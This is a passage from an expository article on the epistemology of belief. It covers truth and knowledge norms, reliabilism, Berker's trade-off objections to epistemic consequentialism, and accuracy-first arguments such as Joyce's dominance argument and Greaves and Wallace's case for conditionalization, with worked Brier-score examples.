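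Piazza's repair is the more cautious principle that a person has a reason not to do something if she has no reason to rule out that it would lead to something bad. Someone who doesn't want to get wet and has no idea whether it is raining has a reason not to leave her umbrella behind. Similarly, someone with no evidence about the number of ducks cannot rule out that believing it is even would give her a false belief, or that believing it is odd would. She has a reason against each belief, so the remaining option is to suspend judgement.

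The repaired argument supports the norm to follow the evidence, but it also implies that there are other reasons for belief. Its principles concern good and bad things in general, and true belief is not the only good thing. Suppose again that a sick scientist would be more likely to recover if he believed that he would. Recovery is good, so McHugh's principle implies that the belief's helpful effect is a reason to hold it, even if the scientist's test results are grim. Many philosophers deny that such effects are reasons for belief, because they think nobody can arrive at a belief by reasoning from them. Piazza considers several attempts to show that people sometimes do, and concludes that they all fail and that McHugh's strategy therefore fails too.

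One could restrict the principle to epistemic goods, so that the scientist's recovery gave him only a practical reason to want the belief. But the original principle was appealing because we accept it independently of this debate, for umbrellas as much as for beliefs, and the restricted version has no such support. It would also have to exclude cases in which one unsupported belief would lead to many true ones. These cases are a problem for any theory that justifies beliefs by the accuracy they produce.

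### Whether anyone ought to believe the truth

The argument from truth to evidence also depends on its second step, from what is correct to what someone should believe. The simplest way to make this step is to read the truth norm as a duty: a person ought to believe that p if and only if p. A common objection is that there are far too many truths for anyone to believe. Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?*, raise a problem that would remain even for someone who could believe any number of truths.

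The proposition "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" could easily be true, say on a remote island. If it is true, the duty requires a person to believe it. But if she believed it, she would believe that it is raining, which would make the proposition false, and the duty would then forbid her to believe it. Roy Sorensen calls such propositions "blindspots". Nobody can satisfy a duty to believe one, because the duty disappears as soon as anyone believes it.

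Raleigh replies that blindspots are not a problem for a negative norm. If the norm only forbids false beliefs, a person can satisfy it by not believing the proposition about the rain. Whiting, in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, questions the assumption that "correct" means "what one ought to believe", and defends a version on which people *may* believe what is true. With blindspots, this permission oddly lapses as soon as anyone uses it, but it does not require the impossible. However, neither norm requires anyone to believe anything. They might explain why people should not believe without evidence, but not why the physician would be wrong to form no opinion despite overwhelming test results.

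Blindspots also affect the fourth step of the argument, that evidence for a proposition indicates that believing it would be correct. Suppose a perfectly reliable weather service tells Anna that it is raining and that she does not believe it is. She has excellent evidence for both claims, but she can see that if she believed both, the second would be false. A simple rule to believe whatever the evidence supports gives the wrong result here, and a concern for true belief explains why she should not follow it. The case is unusual, but it is some evidence that truth has a role in the norm beyond evidential support.

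In *Against the Truth Norm*, Carr argues that no interpretation of the duty to believe all and only truths gives acceptable results. Carr treats the duty as describing an ideal state of mind and asks which truths a person in that state would believe.

Perhaps in the ideal state Mary would believe all the truths about the world as it actually is. Nobody is omniscient, so there is some truth that Mary does not actually believe, such as that a certain coin landed heads, and it is also true that she does not believe it. In the ideal state she would believe both that the coin landed heads and that she does not believe it did. The second belief would be false, so the duty to believe only truths would require her to believe a falsehood.

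Perhaps, instead, Mary in the ideal state would believe all the truths about the world as it would then be. One of those truths would be that she is omniscient, so the duty would require the real Mary, who knows very little, to believe that she is omniscient. Mary could also be omniscient in a world without cats, where she would believe that there are none. It would then not be true that the real Mary ought to believe that there are cats.

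Carr next supposes that the ideal world is as much like the real one as Mary's omniscience allows. Mary would then know how to cure cancer. If she told nobody, she would be strangely secretive and would know it, so the real Mary ought to believe that she is strangely secretive. If she told people, the real Mary ought to believe that she is going to spread the cure. If her omniscience lasted only a moment, the real Mary ought to believe that she is about to lose almost all her beliefs. These beliefs are false, but their falsity does not mean that Mary has failed as a believer.

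Asking people only to be as accurate as they can does not solve the problem. Suppose that p is true and that nobody has a credence in p above 0.5. The most accurate credences anyone could have without changing these facts are 0.5 in p and 0 in its negation. These credences are incoherent, because credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1.

Carr concludes that there is no objective duty to have true or accurate beliefs. Carr acknowledges that the argument is inductive, so someone may still find a reading of this duty that works. The objections do not apply to norms that depend on a person's evidence, but they threaten one explanation of those norms, which is that we should follow the evidence because doing so is our best means of believing as we objectively ought to.

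The truth norm in its original form is harder to refute. It classifies beliefs one at a time, and nothing absurd follows from the claim that Mary's belief about the coin is correct if it is true. Problems arise when philosophers treat this classification as a description of everything she ought to believe. Someone who wants to use the truth norm to explain why evidence matters would do better to avoid a duty to believe every truth, and to explain directly why a person should care whether the beliefs she forms are correct.

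### Why a standard should matter

Charles Côté-Bouchard, whom Horst quotes, argues that the truth norm is not enough to give anyone a reason for belief. He points out that writing the same number twice in a sudoku column is incorrect, but a person may have no reason to avoid it. Similarly, we can accept that false beliefs are incorrect and still ask whether there is any good reason to have correct ones. If a defender replies that the word "correct" already implies such a reason, they are using the truth norm only to assert that we have one, not to explain why.

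In *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, Hanson (2024) offers a new argument that epistemic norms are built into activities such as forming beliefs. He points out that chess has two types of constitutive norm: rules about which moves are legal and a standard for good moves. Horst compares the truth norm to the standard for good moves. This is the better comparison, because someone who makes a bad move is still playing chess, just as someone with a false belief still has a belief.

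A common reply to Côté-Bouchard is that people can give up games but cannot give up belief. Horst thinks this misses the important difference between the two. He imagines a creature that has to play chess for its whole life. If someone bribed it to lose, it could deliberately make a bad move without being any worse at chess.

According to Horst, the key is how competent people respond to the standard. A father who could checkmate his young son may choose a weaker move so as not to discourage him, and a French teacher may misspell verbs on the blackboard to test her class. Neither shows a lack of skill, because skill at chess or spelling requires responding to what is correct only if one wants to get it right. But a woman who has clear evidence that her partner is cheating on her and does not believe it is a worse believer for it, even if she has no wish to know. Horst proposes that a sufficient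 reason for belief simply is a consideration that competent believers would respond to whether or not they want to get it right.

This is the best reply to the objection from games, and it also explains the difference between complying with the evidence and merely conforming to it. A competent believer responds to evidence because it is evidence, unlike the doctor with the lucky number. Maguire and Woods could accept Horst's description of competence but deny that it settles what anyone ought to believe, since they think only practical reasons have that authority. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, similarly denies that belief has any normativity of its own, and traces all valid prescriptions about belief to moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic value. Grajner (2026), in *The Source of Epistemic Normativity*, traces the authority of epistemic norms to people's identities,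 and ultimately to the value of humanity.

Even if Horst is right, accuracy only partly explains why competent believers respond to evidence whether or not they want the truth. Chess moves also have a standard of correctness, but competent players do not respond to it unconditionally. The existence of a standard therefore cannot explain why believers respond to evidence unconditionally, so some further fact about belief must explain it.

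### Knowledge as the standard

Some philosophers agree that belief has a built-in standard but think that the standard is knowledge. Pascal Engel adopts this view because of a tension between truth and evidence. A norm of truth is hard to follow because people often cannot tell what is true, while a norm of evidence allows them to believe falsehoods. Knowledge requires both truth and good support. In *The Right in the Good*, Littlejohn similarly argues that the fundamental epistemic good is knowledge rather than accuracy, because a belief's value depends on its ability to give us reasons.

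Whiting also connects belief with reasons, but he requires only that the belief be true. He proposes that belief aims to supply facts that count for or against doing things. If Hayley believes that a new Wenders film is showing, and it is, she has a reason to go to the cinema. If the film isn't showing, she has no such reason, however happy the belief makes her. A lucky guess would meet this standard. But suppose a driver guesses that an exit leads to San Jose, and it does. That fact counts in favour of taking the exit, but it is doubtful that it guides her, since she might have guessed the same if the exit had led somewhere else. If beliefs are good because they let facts guide us, a belief needs more than truth to be good.

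If the standard for belief is knowledge, the need to believe for good reasons is part of the standard, and no separate principle has to supply it. According to the truth norm, by contrast, a belief based on nothing is fully correct if it happens to be true, and evidence is only a means of finding correct beliefs. If the doctor with the lucky number believed outright that an infected patient was infected, her belief would meet the truth norm but would not be knowledge.

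A knowledge norm could also explain why a high probability is sometimes not enough for belief. Someone with one ticket in a very large lottery has overwhelming evidence that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. They think she can know it after reading the result in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint results more often than tickets win. Littlejohn uses a similar contrast, about what it is rational to believe, to argue that theories based on the value of true belief can never provide the right threshold for belief. He acknowledges that both judgements he relies on are controversial.

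Despite these advantages, the knowledge norm makes it harder to explain why evidence matters. If good evidence is part of what makes a belief knowledge, then explaining the importance of evidence by the importance of knowledge is partly circular. Philosophers who think that knowledge has no such parts can avoid the circle, but they still need to explain why people usually cannot have knowledge without evidence. The physician's misleading test results also remain a problem, because defenders of the knowledge norm still need a principle for getting from that norm to what she should believe given her information.

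The view is also difficult to extend to credences. Littlejohn argues that partial beliefs lack the feature that makes outright beliefs good, so his theory of value cannot be used to derive norms for credences in the way that defenders of accuracy hope to use theirs. He also rejects their assumption that a belief is rational because it belongs to the option that contains the most epistemic good. He thinks this problem would remain even if they replaced accuracy with knowledge, because he denies that people should promote the good of knowledge in this way.

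## Accuracy as a good to be promoted

Many epistemologists have assumed that people should promote the good in belief, though Littlejohn denies this. These epistemologists treat accurate belief much as utilitarians treat happiness, as a good worth producing, and they think epistemic norms hold because following them tends to produce accurate beliefs.

Philosophers call this view epistemic consequentialism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides any such theory into three steps. The theorist first identifies what is good for its own sake, then ranks things by how well they lead to it, and then uses the ranking to determine which beliefs are justified. Veritists agree about the first step but disagree about what to rank.

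### Direct and indirect versions

In the direct version, we rank beliefs themselves, and a belief is justified if holding it would promote accuracy better than the alternatives would. In the indirect version, we rank ways of forming beliefs, and a belief is justified if it was formed in a way that promotes accuracy well enough. Utilitarians differ in the same way. An act utilitarian asks whether telling a particular lie would increase happiness, while a rule utilitarian asks whether the lie conforms to the rules that would most increase happiness if people generally accepted them.

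In both versions, only epistemic goods count, whether or not anyone wants them. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) compares this with hedonism, under which a pleasure can be good even if nobody desires it.

Berker, a leading critic of the view, thinks most epistemologists accept it without argument. He finds it even in BonJour, who invented the clairvoyant case as an objection to reliabilism but also described justification as a means to truth.

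### How reliabilism explains the importance of evidence

The best-known indirect theory is the reliabilism that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Goldman thought of perception, memory and inference as processes that form new beliefs from experiences or earlier beliefs. On his theory, a belief that comes straight from perception is justified if perception produces mostly true beliefs. Inference needs a different test, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. Goldman required that the inference usually produce true beliefs when its premises are true, and that the premises be justified. The process has to be reliable enough, but it need not be the most reliable one available.

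Suppose the physician reads her patient's test results and concludes outright that the patient is infected. Reading a report is a reliable way to learn its contents, and inferring infection from results like these gives a true belief for ninety patients in a hundred. Her belief is therefore justified, even if the patient is healthy. The same belief would be unjustified if she had reached it by consulting her lucky number, because that method would often mislead her about other patients.

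This is an advantage over scoring each belief separately, which gives the two doctors the same score when they agree. Reliabilists can explain why it is better to comply with the evidence than merely to conform to it, because they look at how a belief was formed. Gélineau (2025) adds in *The true, the good and the justified* that whenever someone proposes a method for forming beliefs, it is relevant to ask whether the method tends to produce true ones. This is easy to understand if reliability is what makes a method good.

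However, the reliabilist's explanation makes the importance of evidence depend entirely on results. If reading tea leaves reliably revealed who committed a murder, she would have to count it as a way of forming justified beliefs. Her explanation also relies on the physician's success with other patients, and it isn't obvious why that success should justify a false belief about this one.

### Firth's case and the separateness of propositions

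Roderick Firth raised the standard objection to the direct version with cases in which one unsupported belief would lead to many true ones. In a variation that Berker takes from Richard Fumerton, a scientist has thought carefully about whether God exists and concluded that he does not. A religious organisation would pay for her research, but it gives grants only to believers, and she is too bad a liar to deceive its review board. If she could make herself believe in God, she would get the grant and replace many false scientific beliefs with true ones.

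Believing in God would promote accuracy better than the alternatives, so the direct version implies that the belief would be justified. Almost everyone thinks it would be unjustified. The scientist may have a good practical reason to acquire the belief, but funding for her research is not evidence that God exists.

Berker thinks the case reveals a mistake in the structure of the theory. Critics of utilitarianism often imagine a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy one and using his organs. They object that a benefit to the five does not compensate the man who dies, and that utilitarians ignore "the separateness of persons". Berker argues that epistemic consequentialists similarly ignore the separateness of propositions. Whether a belief in one proposition is justified does not depend on whether holding it would help someone believe the truth about others. He considers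 this principle firmer than its ethical counterpart. Most people accept that we may sometimes burden one person to help many, but Berker thinks it is never acceptable to sacrifice accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about others.

A consequentialist could try to avoid the scientist's case by counting only the accuracy of her present beliefs, or by ignoring anything her belief causes. Berker objects that nothing in the theory motivates these restrictions. If true beliefs are good, it is hard to see why future ones should not count. Someone working through a hard question also wants the right answer when she finishes, which may be an hour from now.

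Berker also argues that the restrictions still allow other trade-offs. Suppose that three claims are equally plausible but cannot all be true, and a trustworthy friend tells someone that exactly one is false. She spends a few minutes trying to work out which, then gives up and goes back to believing all three. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, her two true beliefs outweigh her false one. If a false belief is nine times as bad, a puzzle with eleven claims gives the same result, because ten true beliefs outweigh one false one. Berker thinks that she should suspend judgement until she has reason to think one claim less plausible than the rest.

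This example is less damaging than it seems. In the longer puzzle, each claim has a probability of 10/11, so believing it has a positive expected value considered alone:

$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 1-\tfrac{1}{11}\times 9=\tfrac{1}{11}$$

Someone who believes a set of claims they know to be inconsistent may be wrong to do so, but they do not have to sacrifice accuracy about any one claim to gain accuracy about the others.

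Another of Berker's examples avoids this difficulty. A man concludes that a woman loves him by picking the petals off a daisy. He is extraordinarily good at introspection, and whenever he forms a belief he immediately forms true beliefs about it, such as that he has it and that he formed it on a sunny Saturday. He then does the same for each of those beliefs. If he forms three beliefs about each belief, at three levels, he gains 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 true beliefs. Berker stipulates that he would not have gained them by believing the opposite. The restrictions do not exclude these true beliefs, because he gains them immediately and his having the belief about the woman is part of what makes them true, not merely a cause of their being true. Yet the daisy gives him no reason to think that she loves him.

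### Indirect rules that forbid trade-offs

Reliabilists have a reply to all these cases. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014), in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, explain that a reliabilist assesses a process by looking forward to the proportion of true beliefs among those it directly produces, and assesses a belief by looking back to the process it came from. The scientist's belief in God would come from something like believing whatever will bring in money, which is not a reliable process. The discoveries that the grant would pay for are irrelevant, because other processes would produce them.

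Berker suspects that the restriction to direct products is arbitrary, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn give an independent reason for it. Suppose a woman recognises a book on her shelf, reads it, and learns a great deal. We would not count what she learns as evidence that her eyesight is reliable. Seeing where a book is and understanding what it says are different abilities, and we should assess them separately.

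In another of Berker's examples, the trade-off occurs among direct products. Someone believes, whenever she considers whether a number is prime, that it is not. About 92 per cent of the numbers up to a million are not prime, and primes become rarer among larger numbers, so over a large enough range almost all the beliefs she could form this way are true. Her habit therefore seems very reliable, but it leads her to believe that 7 is not prime. Berker denies that true beliefs about other numbers can make her belief about 7 justified.

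Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn doubt that anyone has a mental process dedicated to this one question. But they would accept that if someone had one, her belief that 7 is not prime would be justified. They point out that justified beliefs can be false and that very simple methods can be reliable. They also think statistics alone can justify a belief, as when someone believes that nobody stole his car last night because car theft is rare in his area. She would lose her justification if she knew that 7 is divisible only by itself and 1, and that such numbers are prime.

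The comparison with the car is only partly convincing. The car's owner has evidence for his belief, because he knows that theft is rare. If the woman knows that most numbers are not prime, she has similar evidence, and her belief about 7 is not absurd unless she can check it. But if she doesn't know that primes are rare, her habit is reliable only by luck. The objection is then that reliability is not enough without evidence, which is the same objection BonJour makes with his example of the clairvoyant.

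Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn preserve the ordinary verdict about Firth's case, but it is less clear that they preserve the consequentialist explanation. The woman who finds her book gains a true belief about where it is and many more from reading it, and a veritist has no obvious reason to value the later ones less. We have good reason to leave them out when we assess her eyesight, but that reason concerns how to assess abilities and does not come from the value of accuracy. Sylvan, in *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, argues that a theory is not consequentialist at all if it needs a non-consequentialist restriction to select which consequences count.

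Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij later argue, in *Is Reliabilism a Form of Consequentialism?*, that the objection from trade-offs equivocates, because reliabilism is consequentialist in one sense but not in the sense the objection requires. This is a good defence of reliabilism. But the further reliabilism is from ordinary consequentialism, the less it supports the claim that evidence matters because accuracy is a good to be promoted.

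### Credences that change the facts

Hilary Greaves developed a related problem for credences in 2013. In it, Emily is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out to play. The less confident she is, the more likely they are to come out, and if her credence is 0, they certainly will.

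Suppose that Emily knows all this and matches her other credences to the children's chances of coming out. We can then use the Brier penalty to compare her options:

| Credence that a child is in front of her | Penalty for that credence | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Expected penalty for the other ten credences | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
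| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily can see a child, but her credences would be most accurate overall if she were certain that the child wasn't there. This gain in accuracy doesn't depend on what happens to her beliefs years later, and she knows exactly what it would be. Still, she has excellent evidence that the child is there, and most people would say that she should be confident of it.

Another of Greaves's cases is easier to accept. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If his credence is *x*, his expected penalty is *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero if he is certain of success or certain of failure. It is strange that both extremes should be equally good for accuracy. But whatever credence he adopts will match the chance, so no credence clearly goes against his evidence. A defender of promotion can say that Bob's evidence leaves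 him a choice, but she cannot say this of Emily, whose evidence of the child is the same whatever the other children do.

Berker has a similar example about outright belief. Jane has a serious illness. Her chance of recovery is 90 per cent if she believes that she will recover and 10 per cent otherwise, but she does not know this. She stubbornly believes that she will recover, and Berker says that her belief is unjustified. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn reply that it is unjustified if it comes from wishful thinking, because wishful thinking is generally unreliable. If it comes from a process that produces only beliefs about her recovery, the process is reliable, and they would accept that the belief is justified. They compare Jane to a judge who believes that a defendant will be sentenced and who will pass the sentence herself. But unlike the judge, Jane does not know that the outcome depends on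 her, so her case is another example of reliability without evidence.

A reliabilist can also say that Emily should trust her eyes, because denying what one plainly sees is an unreliable way to form opinions. Accuracy-first epistemologists usually reach the same verdict by comparing credences as if adopting them did not change the facts. Both replies support following the evidence, but they set aside the fact that going against it would make Emily's credences more accurate. If accuracy is a good to be promoted, she could reasonably ask why this fact does not matter.

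### Singer's defence of trade-offs

Daniel Singer's *Right Belief and True Belief* (2023) offers a direct consequentialism that accepts some of these trade-offs. Pettigrew (2024), in *Daniel J Singer's Right Belief and True Belief*, explains that Singer calls a belief correct if it is true. A belief is right if, of the available options, it promotes the best balance of true over false beliefs, including future ones. Singer treats rationality as a separate question because he thinks "rational" and "justified" are terms for evaluating the believer.

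Singer applies these distinctions to Carrie Jenkins's example of the truth fairy. A woman sees a mug of tea in front of her. If she believes it is there, the fairy will make nearly all her other beliefs false, now and in the future. If she disbelieves it, the fairy will make nearly all of them true. Singer says the belief would be correct but disbelief would be right. He finds this much easier to accept than the claim that disbelief would be rational or justified, and he denies that his theory commits him to the latter.

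Singer also explains why disbelief might still seem wrong. Having a true belief rarely makes other beliefs false, so people assume that "truth begets truth" and treat true beliefs as right. This rule of thumb works in almost every ordinary case, but Singer thinks it misleads us about the fairy. He adds that people would often make mistakes or waste time if they tried to work out which beliefs would have the best effects. They do better to develop good habits of belief, even though these sometimes give the wrong result.

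Singer also tries to show that we already accept some trade-offs. A seven-year-old who loves spaceships is too young to understand relativity, so we teach her Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly false but will help her learn the truth later. This is a weak counterexample to Berker. It shows that a teacher may have good reason to cause a false belief, but not that the belief's future benefits justify it. The child's own reason to believe it is presumably that her teacher told her, which is ordinary evidence.

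Pettigrew raises a more serious difficulty. What is right and what is rational naturally seem to coincide when someone knows all the relevant facts. The woman knows about the fairy's offer, and Emily knows how the other children will decide. If disbelief is right for them, and they know why, disbelief would seem to be rational for them too. Singer rejects the assumption that the right and the rational coincide in such cases. He thinks that calling people rational or irrational is part of a social practice of praise and blame that encourages them to form beliefs in ways that lead to accuracy. Pettigrew replies that people might not respond to this praise and blame unless they thought it reflected something genuinely good or bad about them.

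Singer's theory preserves the consequentialist explanation better than reliabilism does, because the promotion of accuracy alone determines which beliefs are right. But it gives up part of what we wanted to explain, because following the evidence becomes a good habit that people should encourage in one another, and it sometimes leads to the wrong belief. Singer can accept the ordinary verdict that the woman would be irrational to deny that the tea is there, but his explanation depends on the effects of praise and blame.

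### Explanation by truth without promotion

Berker calls reliabilists' restrictions arbitrary because he assumes that they value true beliefs the way utilitarians value pleasure. If pleasure is good, it would be strange to ignore some of the ways to produce it. Gélineau denies that true beliefs are good in this sense and thinks reliabilists should reject Berker's assumption. Nobody has to care how many blades of grass are on the lawn of the Parliament building in Ottawa. Even an immortal being with unlimited mental powers would make no mistake by ignoring such facts.

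Reliabilists do not treat true beliefs as valuable in this way when they assess justification. They apply the same standard to a belief about a loved one and a belief about an entry in an old telephone book, although the first matters much more. Gélineau concludes that "epistemic value" is only a placeholder for whatever justification leads to. To decide whether a belief is justified, we should ask whether the person formed it in a way likely to produce a true belief, without trading its accuracy off against that of other beliefs.

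This also answers an objection by Jane Friedman. If people had to acquire as much knowledge as they could, someone who glanced at her desk and noticed only that her water bottle was there would violate a norm, because she could also have noticed the highlighter and the coffee cup. But she has done nothing wrong. If justification does not require people to accumulate true beliefs, the objection does not apply.

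Gélineau's proposal also suggests a better answer to the question about the physician's other patients. Her true beliefs about the ninety infected patients show how likely her method was to lead to a true belief in a case like the healthy patient's. We can consult that record without treating accuracy about the infected patients as more important than accuracy about the healthy one. Berker is right that other true beliefs cannot make up for a false one, such as hers about the healthy patient, but it does not follow that they are irrelevant to whether the false belief is justified.

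The proposal keeps the ordinary verdicts and still explains justification by its connection with truth. But it drops the idea that accuracy explains the norm by being a good to be promoted. Gélineau accepts this, and says that the theory describes the structure of epistemic norms without explaining why people should follow them. They might have reason to because some true beliefs matter, or because others depend on their testimony. Gélineau also argues that the value of truth can explain only some epistemic norms.

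### The clairvoyant and the deceiving demon

Two further tests of reliabilism do not depend on trade-offs. In one, BonJour's clairvoyant forms a belief about the President through a reliable power that he has no evidence of having. The simplest form of reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, which most evidentialists deny.

For a belief to be justified, Goldman's theory also requires that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him not to hold it. The clairvoyant could have reflected that he has no evidence of any special power and that most people who claim to be clairvoyant are wrong. If such reflection is generally reliable and would have led him to suspend judgement, his belief is not justified.

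This gives the verdict most people want, but that verdict is awkward for someone who thinks we should promote accuracy. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn say that people should pay attention to considerations against their beliefs because this helps them reach the truth. It usually does, but the clairvoyant would lose true beliefs by doing so. A reliabilist could instead accept that the clairvoyant's belief is justified, and point out that young children trust their eyes without any evidence that their eyes are reliable. But the child's belief is at least based on visual experience, while the clairvoyant has no similar experience to base his belief on.

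The other test, which Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen described in the 1980s, reverses the situation. Someone has exactly the same experiences and memories as the physician, but a demon deceives her about everything around her. When she seems to read the test results, there is no report and no patient. Almost all her perceptual beliefs are false, so perception is unreliable in her world, and reliabilism seems to imply that her beliefs are unjustified. Yet she responds to her evidence as carefully as the physician does, and most people judge her beliefs to be equally justified.

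Goldman tried several replies. In 1986, he proposed assessing a process by how reliable it is in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so the victim's beliefs are justified. He later distinguished strong justification, which requires reliability, from weak justification, which a person has if she cannot be blamed for using an unreliable method. On this view, the victim's beliefs are only weakly justified. Other reliabilists judge her methods by how well they work in the actual world.

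If we judge the victim's methods by their success in other worlds, we can call her beliefs justified, but not because her methods promote accuracy in her own world. Sylvan compares beliefs to toasters. A toaster that works well here might be useless in a world with different laws of nature, and its ability to make toast here wouldn't make it a good toaster there. If evidence matters only because following it produces accurate beliefs, it should likewise stop mattering in the demon's world. Goldman's distinction avoids this problem by denying that the victim's beliefs are fully justified. But she does better than someone brainwashed into trusting tea leaves, who might be merely blameless, because she weighs her evidence well and would change her mind if it pointed the other way.

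## What follows from scoring beliefs for accuracy

The demon's victim is a problem for theories that judge her by how often her methods lead to true beliefs. Accuracy-first epistemologists instead ask which credences would make sense for someone who cared only about accuracy and did not know what was true. They answer with decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, treating sets of credences as the options and accuracy as the measure of how good each option is.

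Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* traces the programme to a 1998 article by James Joyce. Earlier philosophers had argued that people whose credences don't fit together will accept bets that are certain to lose them money, and critics objected that losing money is only a practical misfortune. Joyce argued that such people do worse even when judged on accuracy alone. Philosophers have since used his method to argue for rules about learning from evidence, matching credences to known chances, and responding to disagreement.

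### Strictly proper scores

These arguments need a scoring rule, and nearly all of them use one that is strictly proper. The Brier penalty shows what this means. Suppose someone has a credence of *c* in a proposition and wonders how well some other credence, *x*, would do. By her own lights, the expected penalty for *x* is:

$$c(1-x)^2+(1-c)x^2=(x-c)^2+c(1-c)$$

Only the term (*x* − *c*)² depends on *x*, and it is smallest when *x* equals *c*. So whatever her credence is, she expects it to score better than any alternative. A scoring rule is strictly proper if this holds for everyone whose credences obey the laws of probability.

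Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the distance from the truth instead of its square, and the physician had a credence of 0.9 that her patient is infected. She would expect a penalty of 0.18 for keeping that credence but only 0.10 for being certain, so she would have a reason to become certain without learning anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Joyce's 2009 argument for strict propriety. For any credences that obey the laws of probability, there is some evidence to which they are the only rational response. If a scoring rule were not strictly proper, someone with such credences could expect other credences to score at least as well and could rationally switch to them, so the original credences would not be the only rational response to that evidence.

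Joyce's argument starts from a claim about what evidence supports. Fitelson, in *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)*, finds the same assumption in Joyce's example against plain distance. A person knows only that a three-sided die is fair, so she has a credence of 1/3 in each outcome. Her total distance from the truth will be 4/3 however the die lands, but it would be only 1 if she had a credence of 0 in every outcome. Joyce concludes that plain distance is a bad measure, because her credences of 1/3 are clearly the right ones. Fitelson agrees about the die, but points out that Joyce relies on an evidential norm to choose the measure of accuracy.

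This is awkward for anyone who hopes to derive every evidential norm from accuracy. Other arguments for particular scoring rules avoid the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two that single out the Brier score, one by Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia, which treats accuracy as closeness to the ideal credences.

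### The dominance argument

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition, p, and 0.6 in its negation, not-p. Whichever is true, her penalty is 0.16 for her credence in the truth and 0.36 for her credence in the falsehood, a total of 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, her total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. She can therefore see that credences of 0.5 would be more accurate without knowing whether p is true.

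In decision theory's terms, credences of 0.5 in a proposition and 0.5 in its negation dominate credences of 0.6 in each, because they score better for accuracy whether the proposition is true or false. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require, among other things, that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Probabilism is the view that rational credences must be coherent.

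A square diagram helps to explain why, for any incoherent credences in p and not-p, some coherent credences are more accurate whether p is true or false. The credence in p runs along the bottom, and the credence in not-p runs up the side. If p is true, the ideal credences are at the bottom right corner, and if it is false, they are at the top left. The coherent credences lie on the diagonal between those two corners. Someone whose credences are off the diagonal can move straight to the nearest point on it, and by Pythagoras's theorem this brings her closer to both corners. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to the corner that represents the truth, so it falls in either case.

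Joyce's argument, which Pettigrew developed in his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, generalises from this example:

1. Accuracy is the only fundamental source of value for credences.
2. The right measure of accuracy is continuous (small changes in credence never make it jump) and strictly proper.
3. It is irrational to have credences that others dominate, provided that nothing dominates those others.
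4. On any such measure, some coherent credences dominate each incoherent set, and nothing dominates a coherent set.
5. So it is irrational to have incoherent credences.

The fourth step is a mathematical theorem. The third is a principle about choice, and it has a proviso because being dominated is sometimes harmless. If someone could have any finite sum of money she named, she could always have named a larger one, but it would be absurd to call every choice irrational. The principle is also plausible only when adopting a credence does not change the facts, unlike in the case of Emily in the garden.

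This result explains what is wrong with incoherent credences without reference to money or evidence, and *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* presents it as holding however we measure accuracy. But coherence is a weak requirement. The physician could pair her 0.9 with a credence of 0.1 that the patient is healthy, and the colleague could pair his 0.1 with a credence of 0.9. Both would then be coherent, so the argument would not count against either.

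### Learning from evidence

Strict propriety seems to make learning irrational, because a person who always expects her present credences to be the most accurate has no apparent reason to change them. Carr's *A modesty proposal* (2019) explains how Hilary Greaves and David Wallace answered this problem in 2006 by comparing plans for responding to evidence, rather than only single sets of credences. A person can expect her present credences to be more accurate than any other particular set and still expect to do better by following a plan that depends on what she learns.

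For example, suppose that before the test the physician has a credence of 0.5 that her patient is infected. She knows that the test comes out positive for 90 per cent of infected patients and for 10 per cent of healthy ones. She can compare three plans using the Brier penalty for her credence in infection:

| Plan | Credence after a positive result | Credence after a negative result | Expected penalty |
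|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Treat the result as conclusive | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Conditionalize | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

To conditionalize is to adopt, after learning some evidence E, the credence one previously had in a proposition on the supposition that E is true:

$$\text{new credence in } H=\frac{\text{old credence in } (H \text{ and } E)}{\text{old credence in } E}$$

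Before the test, the physician has a credence of 0.45 that her patient is infected and will test positive, and a credence of 0.5 that the test will be positive. If it is positive, conditionalizing gives her a credence of 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, that the patient is infected. Greaves and Wallace proved that on any strictly proper measure, a coherent person expects conditionalizing to be more accurate than any other available plan.

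Greaves and Wallace count a plan as available only if it prescribes the same credences whenever the evidence is the same. This excludes a plan to be certain of infection if the patient is infected and certain of health if the patient is healthy. Such a plan would have an expected penalty of zero, but the physician cannot carry it out, because she cannot be sure from the test result whether the patient is infected.

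The theorem also concerns plans made in advance. Suppose the physician plans to move to a credence of 0.9 after a positive result, but ends up at 0.4 after seeing it. She now expects 0.4 to be more accurate than 0.9. Carr suggests that we could fault her by requiring either that she carry out the plan she had expected to be best, or that she now have the credences that some earlier set of credences would have recommended for her evidence. Either would be an addition to the requirement that a person do well as judged by her current credences.

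### People who are unsure what their evidence is

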